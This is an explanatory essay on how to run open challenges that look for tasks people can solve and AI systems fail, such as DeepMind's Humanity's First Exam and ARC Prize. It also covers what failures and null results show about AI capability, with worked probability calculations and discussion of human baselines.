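# Open challenges to find tasks that people can solve and AI cannot: how to run them and what they show about AI capability

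## What these open challenges are and what they are said to show

An open challenge to AI is a public invitation to submit tasks that people can solve but AI systems fail. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened one on November 24, 2026, asking for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the contest runs until December 15 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and offers $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise as prizes.

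The contest accompanies a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers used to compare AI systems. The benchmark, called Humanity's First Exam, has 544 short questions, some in text alone and some with a picture. The paper *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows a neon sign with letters in several colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue, and models from more than one company get it wrong.

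A reader without the picture can try the same task in words. A sign reads OPEN ALL NIGHT, and its letters are coloured red, blue and green in a repeating sequence that ignores the spaces. What colour is the third letter of each word? The answers are green, red and red. This version takes a person longer than looking at a sign, but it is probably easier for a model because there is no picture to interpret. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers on their exam to visual perception.

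A wrong answer about the sign could show a lack of capability or only a lack of reliability. Capability is what a system can do under at least one reasonable way of running it, so a model that reads the sign correctly on one try in four has the capability. Reliability is how consistently a system gives the right answer over repeated attempts and small variations of a task, so the same model is not reliable. Humanity's First Exam measures reliability. Its questions come in families of four, an original and three variations. A model answers each question four times, and a family counts only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% when scored by family.

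A question can qualify as one that AI fails even if every model tested is capable of answering it. DeepMind's staff tried each of their own original questions four times on each of five models, including the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept a question if any model made at least one error, so one wrong answer in twenty was enough.

The claim that people can solve the task also needs evidence. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. Faisal reports that for DeepMind's exam, at least three of four independent raters had to answer each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. So "easy for people" here means most people get most of the questions right.

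### Contests that resemble this one

Three other activities look much like the DeepMind contest, but only one of them, sharing AI failures on social media, is also a search for tasks that ordinary people can solve.

Some challenges collect hard questions from experts. The best known is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions contributed by hundreds of outside specialists. In its call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety asked for problems that non-experts would find difficult. It strongly encouraged writers to have at least five years in a technical job or to be doctoral students or beyond, because questions from undergraduates had tended to be too easy. The person who wrote each question can presumably answer it, but most people would fail the exam, so an AI's failure on it doesn't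 show whether AI can do what people in general can do.

In the ARC Prize the roles are reversed. The organisers search for human-solvable tasks before the contest opens, writing puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and the public builds programs to solve them. The 2026 edition offers $2 million over three tracks, two for solvers and one for research papers. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* gives a human baseline for one version of the puzzles: more than 400 people took the test and averaged 60%, far above the best models of the time. The rules cut entrants off from the internet during scoring, which excludes models that run on their makers' servers, such as GPT and Claude. If every entry fails, that therefore doesn't show that the strongest commercial models would fail too.

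After a new model comes out, people post screenshots of its sillier mistakes on X and Reddit, and the posts spread because the mistakes are funny. Thousands of unpaid people are in effect searching for tasks that humans can solve and AI cannot, but they leave almost no record of the search. A screenshot seldom shows how many questions the poster tried first, or whether the model would make the same mistake again. DeepMind's exam grew partly out of this material. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts, expanded them into a pilot set of 500 questions, and used those to work out which skills to test. They then wrote new questions and required each to have what they call "Shock Value", meaning that a failure by a leading model looks absurd. The exam therefore leans towards failures that people like to share, which may or may not be the ones that matter most in use.

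### CAPTCHAs

The practice of choosing tasks because people pass them and machines fail them comes from computer security. In 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted for their own schools thousands of times. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) describe the poll in *CAPTCHA* and work out the theory of a remedy, a program that generates and grades tests which most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. Yahoo! used one of their designs to stop programs from signing up for free email accounts. It showed visitors a distorted word and asked them to type it.

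Their definition requires at least a fraction α of the human population to pass the test with a probability greater than β. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that only measurement can establish this. The result depends on which humans take part, since colour-blind people may do badly on a test that relies on colours, as the neon sign does. For machines, the test must rest on a problem that no current program solves and that AI researchers agree is hard. Anyone with a program that passes the test more often than some low rate η must be able to turn it into a solution to that problem.

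The word "current" matters because, as von Ahn and colleagues argue, nobody can prove that no program could pass a test that humans pass. The human brain is itself a program that passes it. People can only offer evidence that such a program is hard to write. Von Ahn and colleagues considered a CAPTCHA useful whether or not it is broken, since it tells people from machines while it holds, and breaking it solves a useful problem in AI. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a later paper proposing a replacement for distorted text, mentions reported break rates as high as 60% for the test on Microsoft's Hotmail.

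Von Ahn and colleagues also showed that repetition can separate people from programs if people pass a single round more often than the best program does. By choosing the number of rounds, m, and requiring more than k successes, a designer can bring the human pass rate as close to 1 and the program's as close to 0 as they like. A program with a 0.10 chance of passing once has a 0.01 chance of passing twice in a row. The number of rounds needed generally grows with 1/(β − η)², where β − η is the gap between the human and program pass rates on a single round, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the rounds. DeepMind's exam similarly uses 16 answers per family to expose small weaknesses, but it allows no mistakes, whereas a CAPTCHA designer can set k low enough to allow people a few.

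A CAPTCHA's code is public, but it produces new examples without end, so a program cannot pass by memorising answers. But a submitted question is a single item, so once its answer circulates, a model may get it right from its training data. DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 questions private for this reason.

### Beat the Machine

CAPTCHA designers chose the tasks themselves, but *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a system that paid members of the public to find them. The system tested a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. This one separated web pages with hate speech from those without, so that advertisers could avoid the hateful ones, and it attached a confidence score to each decision. People checking a classifier ordinarily concentrate on low-confidence decisions, where they expect errors. Attenberg and colleagues wanted cases where the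 classifier was confident and wrong.

Random checking would rarely find these cases. For example, hate speech appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, an inspector has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. Those pages will also include around 1,000 harmless ones wrongly flagged as hateful.

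So Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit addresses of pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each real error. Separately recruited judges decided which errors were real. The design needed several changes. At first workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, which made the game dull, so the researchers showed them the classifier's decision immediately. Workers then submitted whatever was easiest to find, mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers made unwanted submissions easy to reject by splitting the job into one task for missed hate speech and another for false alarms. Finally, they tied the bonus to the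 classifier's confidence, so an error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and one made at 75% earned less.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers' submissions with a standard quality check, a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. The hate speech classifier had misjudged 9% of the pages inspected in the sample and 27% of the addresses workers submitted. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the rates were 16% and just over 25%. The two methods differed more in the kind of errors they found than in the number. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors in the sample were near misses.

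The errors the workers found also had patterns in common. A new model trained on some of them could classify the rest fairly well, which suggests that the workers had found whole kinds of cases that the classifier missed, rather than isolated errors. The same model performed poorly on the errors from the random sample.

Workers were deliberately looking for the classifier's errors, so the 27% doesn't measure its error rate. It also doesn't measure how hard the errors were to find, because workers could see the classifier's decision before submitting a page, and the pages they tried and dropped aren't counted.

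*Beat the Machine* is an early example of adversarial data collection, which means paying or asking people to write or find examples that a particular model gets wrong, often while they watch its answers. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* announced a similar public contest in 2020 for images that models misclassified with confidence. Attenberg and colleagues compared their workers to "white hat" hackers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. The open version of this is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid flaws in software. A bounty can also cover flaws in the test instead of the AI. Scale AI, which co-organised Humanity's Last Exam, ran one until March 2025 for mistakes in the exam's questions.

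### Two opposite conclusions

People cite the results of these searches as evidence both for and against AI's capability. More often, they treat a failure as proof that AI falls short of people. Texas A&M University (2026), for example, presented Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026 as so deeply rooted in expert knowledge that current systems consistently fail it. A month earlier, the University of Sydney (2026) had noted that GPT-4o scored just 2.7% when the exam came out, and that the organisers had rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly. That rule made low initial scores almost certain. Scores have since risen, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with the use of tools.

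The opposite argument is that if people look hard for tasks that they can solve and AI cannot, and find none, then AI has caught up. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has proposed this as the sign of general intelligence. A looser version of the argument relies on scores. Dan Hendrycks, one of the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, said that once models pass 50% on it, humans have met their match in this regard, as Fortune (2025) reported. Claude Fable 5.2 is well past that mark. Yet in the same month DeepMind began offering prizes for simple questions that leading models get wrong, and it already had examples, so people could still find failures even though a model had passed the mark.

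It is much easier to support a conclusion from a failure that was found than from a search that found none. A submitted task is a counterexample if there is evidence that people solve it and that a named AI system fails it. One sound counterexample refutes the claim that this system, run in this way, always gets right what people get right. Whether it also counts against the system's capability depends on how often the failure recurs. The strength of a null result, meaning a search that ends without a valid counterexample, depends on how good the search was. If Attenberg and colleagues had relied on their random sample, they would have concluded that the classifier's mistakes were mostly borderline cases. The hateful pages that it passed with full confidence were found by people who were paid up to 50 cents for each one.

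## Decide which claim the search can test

Organisers should write down the claim they want to test before they invite anyone to search, because a failure that settles one claim can leave another almost untouched. Suppose a model gets the colours wrong on the OPEN ALL NIGHT sign. People might cite that wrong answer as evidence about any of these four claims, which run from weakest to strongest:

1. This model sometimes gets this question wrong.
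2. It often gets questions of this kind wrong.
3. It cannot answer questions of this kind.
4. No task remains that people can do and AI cannot.

A single wrong answer proves that the model sometimes gets the question wrong, as long as the organisers' answer key is right. A question could get into DeepMind's exam if the model got it wrong once in twenty attempts, which is enough to support this claim but nothing stronger. A null result means that someone asked the question many times and always got the right answer, but the model may still make rare errors. A model that gets the question wrong 1% of the time has an 82% chance of getting it right 20 times in a row.

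One wrong answer is poor evidence that the model often gets such questions wrong. To measure the error rate, organisers have to pick questions of that kind without knowing whether the model fails them, and then count the errors. A contest that pays for failures gathers a very different sample. But finding no errors is strong evidence against frequent errors, because frequent errors are easy to find. If the model got one question in ten wrong, it would fail at least one of 50 randomly picked questions more than 99% of the time.

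The claim that the model cannot answer such questions means that it fails with any prompt, any number of attempts and any amount of time to think. A single failure shows only that the model failed once when run in one way. If searchers try many questions of that kind and find no failures, the model has answered them all, so the claim is false.

The claim in AI's favour is that no task remains that people can solve and AI cannot. One valid counterexample refutes it. A search that finds none supports it, but no finite search can prove it, because the next task someone tries might be a counterexample.

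### What an empty search is worth

Software testing has the same asymmetry. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. His example was the multiplication circuit of his university's computer, which multiplied 27-bit numbers. Trying each of the 2^54 possible multiplications once, at 2^14 per second, would take about 30,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, and tests could miss whole classes of critical cases. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* (1972), he called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs.

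Dijkstra's solution was to study how the mechanism works inside and prove that if certain cases come out right, all the others must too. He wrote that as long as people treat it as a black box, they can only test it. Entrants in an open challenge see little besides a model's answers, so the model is a black box to them. No one can yet inspect a large model and prove that it will get every everyday question right.

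The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes some exceptions to the rule in its title, which Dijkstra knew about. If a program has a small, finite set of possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A tester can also limit the claim to the inputs that people care about, or prove that some inputs are equivalent and test one from each group. Organisers can limit their claim in the same way. For example, they could take a list of 1,000 signs, colour each in all six orders of three colours, and run all 6,000 questions. But this works less well for a language model than for a multiplier, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Equivalence is even harder to establish, since a model can get one version of a question right and miss another that looks no harder to a person.

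Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that people call such trials "negative", as though they had shown no difference exists. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed, so it had only a 5% chance of detecting a difference that would matter to patients. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their results were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

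A run of weak null results can be just as misleading. Altman and Bland also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five trials found a statistically significant benefit, yet all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Someone who counted the other 19 as evidence against the drugs would have reached the wrong conclusion, and doctors took a long time to appreciate the treatment. Similarly, if ten small contests each find no counterexample, the reason may only be that small contests seldom find one.

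Taken literally, though, the title of Altman and Bland's article is too strong. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that a failed search does count as evidence of absence under three conditions: the searcher is not already certain of the answer, the search is more likely to turn something up if the thing exists than if it doesn't, and the searcher takes account of everything else they know. A lack of bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. An open challenge would have the same problem if the company that makes the model fixed every reported failure before the judges could rerun it, because the judges would then confirm no failures, however many the entrants had found.

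The philosopher Elliott Sober applied probability to the same problem in 2009, with the fossil record as his main example. On a probabilistic view, the failure to find fossils of intermediate forms counts against common ancestry, but only slightly if such animals would rarely have left fossils that anyone could find.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that researchers who study the distant past regularly argue from missing evidence that they had little hope of finding. Brewer's explanation is that these arguments are useful because they lead researchers to investigate related hypotheses. A null result can likewise be useful to a challenge's organisers if it makes them check whether the entrants knew where to look or whether the judges threw out valid cases. That is a reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't make the null result stronger evidence.

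### The calculation

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that there are tasks which people solve and a given AI system fails. They run a search that would find such a task 90% of the time if there were any, and it finds nothing. In 200 cases like this one, such tasks would exist in 100, and the search would miss them in 10 of those. In the other 100, the search would always find nothing. That makes 110 searches that find nothing, and the tasks exist in 10 of them, so the probability that such tasks exist has fallen from 50% to 9%.

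With a search that would find them only 20% of the time, 80 of the first 100 searches come up empty, which makes 180 in all. The probability is then 80 in 180, or 44%, so the search has changed very little. In general, if *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the chance that the search finds a task when there is one, the probability after a null result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Initial confidence also matters. In November 2026, DeepMind published examples of tasks that people can solve and AI cannot, so a person who has seen them might reasonably start out 95% confident that such tasks exist for any similar model.

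| Chance of finding a task if one exists | Probability after a null result, starting from 50% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 94% |
| 90% | 9% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

Organisers rarely know *d*, and they can easily overestimate it by counting entrants. If a task exists and five independent searches each have a 20% chance of finding it, all five will miss it about 33% of the time. Five failed searches would therefore lower the probability that such a task exists from 50% to about 25%. But if all five groups try the same puzzles about counting letters, the last four add almost nothing to the chance of finding one.

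The formula also assumes that judges never accept a bad case. Suppose the weaker search produces an accepted case 20% of the time when such tasks exist and, because judges sometimes make mistakes, 5% of the time when they don't. An accepted case then raises the probability that such tasks exist from 50% to 80%, which is well short of proof. One *valid* case refutes the claim that no such tasks exist, so much of the work of running a challenge is making sure that cases are valid.

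### When one success settles the question

The asymmetry reverses for the claim that an AI system cannot do something. One success refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it. Each failure is a null result from another search, for a way of running the system that works. The same formula applies, with *p* as the probability that some way works. If *p* starts at 50%, and the first prompt has a 30% chance of revealing the ability if it exists, there is still a 41% chance that the system can do the task after that prompt fails.

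The way a system is run includes its harness, the software that gives the model its task, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded that much of the test was beyond the model.

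A success has to be more than a lucky guess. There are 27 ways to assign three colours to the three letters asked about on the OPEN ALL NIGHT sign. If 100 people each posted one random guess, about four would be right. Anyone who claims that a model can read such signs should therefore publish the prompt and show that it works on new signs.

This reversal causes trouble for the claim that no task remains which people can do and AI cannot, because the claim contains "cannot". It means that for every task people can do, some way of running an AI system does it too. A search that finds no task only people can do doesn't prove the claim, because nobody can try every task. A task the system fails doesn't finally refute it either, because nobody can try every way of running the system, and someone may find a better prompt the next day. Organisers can avoid this second problem by naming the system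 and the permitted ways of running it in advance. "Cannot" then becomes "did not, when run like this", which a finite number of attempts can show, but the result applies only to those ways of running it.

### The criterion for human-level generality

François Chollet proposed his criterion in December 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's o3 model had just made a large jump on the first set of ARC puzzles. He didn't think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy tasks. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. The following March, ARC Prize (2025) adopted the idea as its definition for measuring AGI, which it would consider achieved when the gap between what is easy for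 humans and what is hard for AI is zero.

Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American (*AI's Achilles Heel*) that AGI has arrived once nobody can think of a problem that people solve and AI doesn't. He said it hasn't arrived as long as ARC Prize "or humanity in general" can still find one. Kamradt called this an observational definition, and he also gave a second definition, that an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of a human. According to a summary of one of his talks (AI Engineer, 2025), he uses people as the reference point because they are the only demonstrated example of general intelligence.

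It is easier to show that a system falls short of AGI than to show that it has reached AGI. One task is enough to show that a system falls short, if people solve the task and the system fails under every reasonable way of running it that anyone has tried. Showing that a system has reached AGI would require all of humanity to search for such a task indefinitely and find none. In practice, people can observe only that those who tried hard have stopped succeeding, not that creating such tasks is impossible.

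One objection is that the set of tasks isn't fixed. The criterion covers every task that anyone might invent, and the inventors adapt to the systems they test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its third benchmark, accepts that the gap between people and AI is "definitionally a moving target" and that new versions are needed as AI improves. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the target will ever stop moving. Supporters can answer that designers are meant to adapt, because if skilled designers study a system's weaknesses and still cannot write a task that it fails, that is better evidence than any score on a fixed test. This is a good answer, but it makes the verdict depend on how skilled the designers are and how long they keep trying.

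A more serious objection is that a clever enough search may always find such a task. A Finnish speaker could write any number of questions that other Finnish speakers find easy and an English professor gets wrong, but this wouldn't show that the professor lacks general intelligence. Similarly, an AI system that works differently from a human brain will probably have its own weaknesses, and people may keep finding them even if the system is better than people at almost everything. If the criterion is read strictly, perhaps no system could meet it without sharing all our strengths.

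The professor still counts as intelligent because she could learn Finnish. *ARC-AGI-3* takes roughly this approach. It defines AGI as requiring the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and not just a fixed set of capabilities. The emphasis on learning goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper on the ARC puzzles, which treated intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. By this definition, an isolated failure matters less than how much practice the system needs to overcome it. A failure to read coloured signs is minor if the system learns to read them after two examples, as a person might.

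But a challenge that collects single questions can't test this version of the claim, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't show how fast the system would learn. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a person or an AI system into an unfamiliar game, without instructions, and counts the moves it takes to complete each level. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count as moves. The paper calls it an "opinionated decision" to combine data, time, computing power and risk into a single count of moves. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Yet ARC Prize cautions against treating near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). A null result is no more conclusive under the revised definition, because "any skill" is as open-ended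 as "any task".

The criterion also ignores everything that AI can do and people can't. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics on which most people would score close to zero. A system like this could outperform people at most intellectual work and still fail the criterion because it misreads coloured letters. Kamradt answers that such a system has "spiky intelligence", meaning that it may pass any graduate-level exam but still lacks a human's ability to generalise.

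That is a reasonable answer if the goal is to measure generality. But a system that meets the criterion will be well beyond human level, because it will match people on every task and beat them on many. No individual can do everything that people can do, so if "people can do it" means that somebody can, a typical person would fail the test too. Kamradt said that the combined answers of five to ten people would cover all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but the average person solved only about two thirds of them.

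A simpler decision is whether physical tasks count. Chollet and Kamradt don't exclude them when stating the criterion, and Kamradt's examples of things people learn outside their "training data" include driving a car and riding a bike. The Wozniak Coffee Test, an older proposal listed by AGI Society, requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. If tasks like this count, a chatbot fails because it has no body, and the first physical task submitted ends the challenge. Excluding them limits the claim to what a person can do through a screen. ARC Prize takes this narrower option in practice, and its games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

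### How to write a claim that can be settled

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society pointed out that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Nobody can settle a claim in that form. People who want to bet on such a claim have to define it more carefully, because they must eventually agree on who won.

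One attempt is on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* is a question about whether, by the end of 2026, there will still be a simple text task that most people can do and the top large language models (LLMs) can't. Its author set out who may compete and how:

- The task must test reasoning and need nothing more than pen and paper. It counts if most literate people aged 12 to 70 could probably solve it after an hour of training with an expert. Tasks that need specific knowledge, schooling beyond primary level or human senses that some models lack don't count.
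- People get the hour of training, then pen and paper.
- LLMs get the best prompt that anyone can find, limited only by how much text the model can take in. They can use their own output as a scratchpad, but they can't run code, search the internet or use other outside tools.
- An LLM must be available to at least tens of thousands of people outside any single organisation.

The question resolves YES if, by the end of the year, people know of a task that most humans can solve and no LLM can. It resolves NO when it becomes clear that at least one LLM released in 2026 can solve every task that most humans can.

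These rules deal with several of the objections to Chollet's criterion by leaving out physical tasks, comparing the models with most people instead of the best person, and allowing both sides some instruction. They also test capability rather than reliability, because anyone can supply a better prompt. One trader commented that ChatGPT had just counted two of the letter *s* in "Blessings", which has three. That error wouldn't settle the question if another prompt or another model gets the count right. Most of the failures on DeepMind's exam wouldn't settle it either, since they come from misreading pictures and many happen only some of the time.

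The rules still don't cover every case. Suppose one model can do every simple task except counting letters, and another can do every simple task except following a route on a grid. Then the answer isn't YES, because some LLM can solve each task, but it isn't NO either, because no single LLM can solve them all. Nor can anyone fully check either outcome, since YES requires every prompt to fail on every model and NO requires one model to succeed at every task. In practice somebody has to make a judgement, and the author invited people to discuss particular tasks in the comments. One trader asked whether keeping a password secret would count. Another thought not, partly because it tests gullibility more than reasoning and partly because most people would give up the password for $10,000.

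An undated snapshot of *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* shows 35 traders and a 64% chance of YES. A snapshot of an earlier version about the end of 2024, *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, shows 95%. The rules are more useful than these figures, which are weak evidence about AI because so few people were betting, and with play money.

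Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* handled a similar claim by naming a judge. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had predicted that before 2026 LLMs would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. The question's author asked the public for counterexamples and promised to evaluate them in January 2026 using their own best judgement. By default, Manifold users counted as typical white-collar workers unless they had very unusual skills. This leaves a lot to one person's discretion, but everyone knows in advance who will decide and when.

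Organisers of an open challenge can also make the claim about the contest itself. For example, they might predict that nobody will submit a qualifying written question by the closing date. A question qualifies if at least nine out of ten adults answer it correctly within five minutes and a named model gets it wrong in at least half of 20 attempts with each of three published prompts. The prediction is false if one qualifying question arrives in time, and true otherwise. A true prediction is evidence that no such questions exist, and the strength of that evidence depends on *d*, the chance that these entrants would have found one if there were any.

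## Show that people can solve the task

When organisers say that people can solve a task, they may mean that somebody has solved it or that most people would. The same test results can give very different figures for the two. One study of the first ARC puzzles recruited 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. Each puzzle went to ten workers, and for 99% of the puzzles at least one of them found the solution. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions both results. Organisers could honestly report either figure as "human performance", so they should state which one they mean.

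The post is mainly about the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second set of puzzles, which listed a human panel at 100%. This meant that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle had solved at least part of it. By the post's estimate, the average person solved at most about 53% of the puzzles used to rank models. The human figure for the first set, 98%, was the score of one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people took about 300 seconds on each new puzzle, against 30 on each old one, yet comparing 98% with 100% would suggest that the new puzzles were slightly easier for people.

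### Solvable or easy

ARC Prize used a similar rule for the games in ARC-AGI-3. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed every level the first time they saw it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this the minimum "easy for humans" threshold, which overstates how easy the games are. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players completed the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players finished. The private games, which ARC Prize uses to score models, are harder.

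| Public game | Players | Completed every level | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 39% to 94% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 21% to 79% |
| lf52 | 11 | 4 | 11% to 69% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 2% to 43% |

The rule does show that people can solve the games. ARC Prize rejected levels that a program pressing buttons at random could complete more than once in 10,000 tries, so two people who finish a whole game haven't done it by luck. But a game is "solvable by humans" if the best people in a small group can finish it, and "easy for most humans" only if the typical person finds it easy. The evidence supports both claims for r11l but only the first for bp35.

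The figures also depend on what counts as solving. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 completed all nine levels, but at least ten completed six or more. People could probably solve the game if solving means learning how it works, but most couldn't if it means finishing it.

### How many people to test

If two of ten people solve a task, the estimated solving rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5% to 56%. The task could therefore be one that hardly anyone can solve or one that more than half of people can. If only 2.5% of people could solve it, a group of ten would still include two or more solvers about one time in 40, and if 56% could, a group of ten would include two or fewer about as often.

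An organiser who tests many tasks and keeps those that pass will keep some that passed by chance. The LessWrong post makes this point about ARC-AGI-2, where more than 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers. With that many failures, some of the puzzles that passed were probably also too hard, and passed only because they happened to be given to two of the few people who could solve them. The table gives the chance that a task passes under each of three rules.

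| True share of people who can solve the task | At least 2 of 10 solve it | At least 3 of 4 solve it | At least 9 of 10 solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 30% | 85% | 8% | under 1% |
| 50% | 99% | 31% | 1% |
| 90% | over 99% | 95% | 74% |

DeepMind used the three-of-four rule for its exam. With only four people per question, the rule excludes nearly all tasks that few people can solve, but it still accepts almost a third of those that half of people can solve. ARC Prize's rule suits a search for tasks that somebody can solve. ARC Prize's developers also reworked games that failed, and a second round of testing gives a game another chance to pass. A game that one person in ten can solve would have a 46% chance of passing at least one of two rounds if the changes didn't make it easier.

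Short questions need a stricter rule than long games because people can guess the answers. If ten people guessed the three colours in the OPEN ALL NIGHT question at random, at least two would be right about 5% of the time. With a yes-or-no question, at least two of ten guessers would be right 99% of the time, so meeting the two-of-ten rule would not show that people can solve it.

To show that at least nine out of ten adults can answer a question, organisers need to test more people than most contests do. If all 30 people tested answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of adults who can answer starts at 88%. Raising the lower end above 90% takes 36 correct answers out of 36, or 53 out of 54 if one person answers wrongly. Few organisers can test that many people on every submission, but they can do it for the handful on which the contest's conclusion depends.

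Some researchers instead test a few people on many items. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 pictures that people have to keep looking back at, for example to follow a rope through a tangle. Three people scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%, an average of 96.1%, and took about 34 seconds per item. The best model without tools, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and the best of three agents that could write and run their own image-processing code scored 50.6%. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

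The three people gave 245 correct answers out of 255, which rules out luck and shows that some people can do these tasks. This is much weaker evidence about people in general. Even though all three did well, the share of the population who would do as well could still be as low as 29%. The real share is probably far higher, judging by how easy the tasks look, but testing each person on 85 items instead of one doesn't make that judgement any firmer.

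### Who takes part, and for how much money

The person who submits a task wrote the answer, so the organisers need other people, who haven't seen the task, to show that people can solve it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, without choosing them for any special skill and without mentioning AI. But they were all willing to spend 90 minutes there for the money, so they may not be typical even of people in San Francisco.

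Participants got $115 to $140 for coming, plus $5 for each game they completed. The bonus encouraged them to try, but also to give up on hard games, because in a fixed 90 minutes someone who abandons a hard game and completes two easy ones earns more than someone who persists. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* raised this problem with the similar payments for ARC-AGI-2, and the timings for ARC-AGI-3 suggest it matters. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although nobody asked players to wrap up until 20 minutes had passed. Many of those people might have finished with more patience, so the 42% measures willingness to continue as well as ability. Organisers could avoid this by giving everyone a set number of tasks, so that skipping one doesn't free up time to earn money on another.

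A few participants rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones. *ARC-AGI-3* leaves their sessions out of the analysis because it attributes this behaviour to a misreading of the payment rules, though they may have read the rules correctly. An attempt also had to include more than 30 actions to count, so someone who quit early doesn't appear as a failure. Both exclusions are defensible if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try, but they probably raise the human success rate. Organisers who exclude anyone should write the rule before they see the results and publish the success rate with and without those people.

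The time people get should also fit the claim. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, tested 90 people on three visual search tasks, such as finding a 2 among 5s. People seldom make mistakes on these tasks when they can look for as long as they like, so the researchers limited how long each picture stayed on screen, for example to 1.5 seconds. This produced enough errors to show which versions people found harder, and the researchers could then check whether models found the same ones harder. The time limit was right for comparing patterns of errors, but it would be wrong for an open challenge because the human score would understate what people can do.

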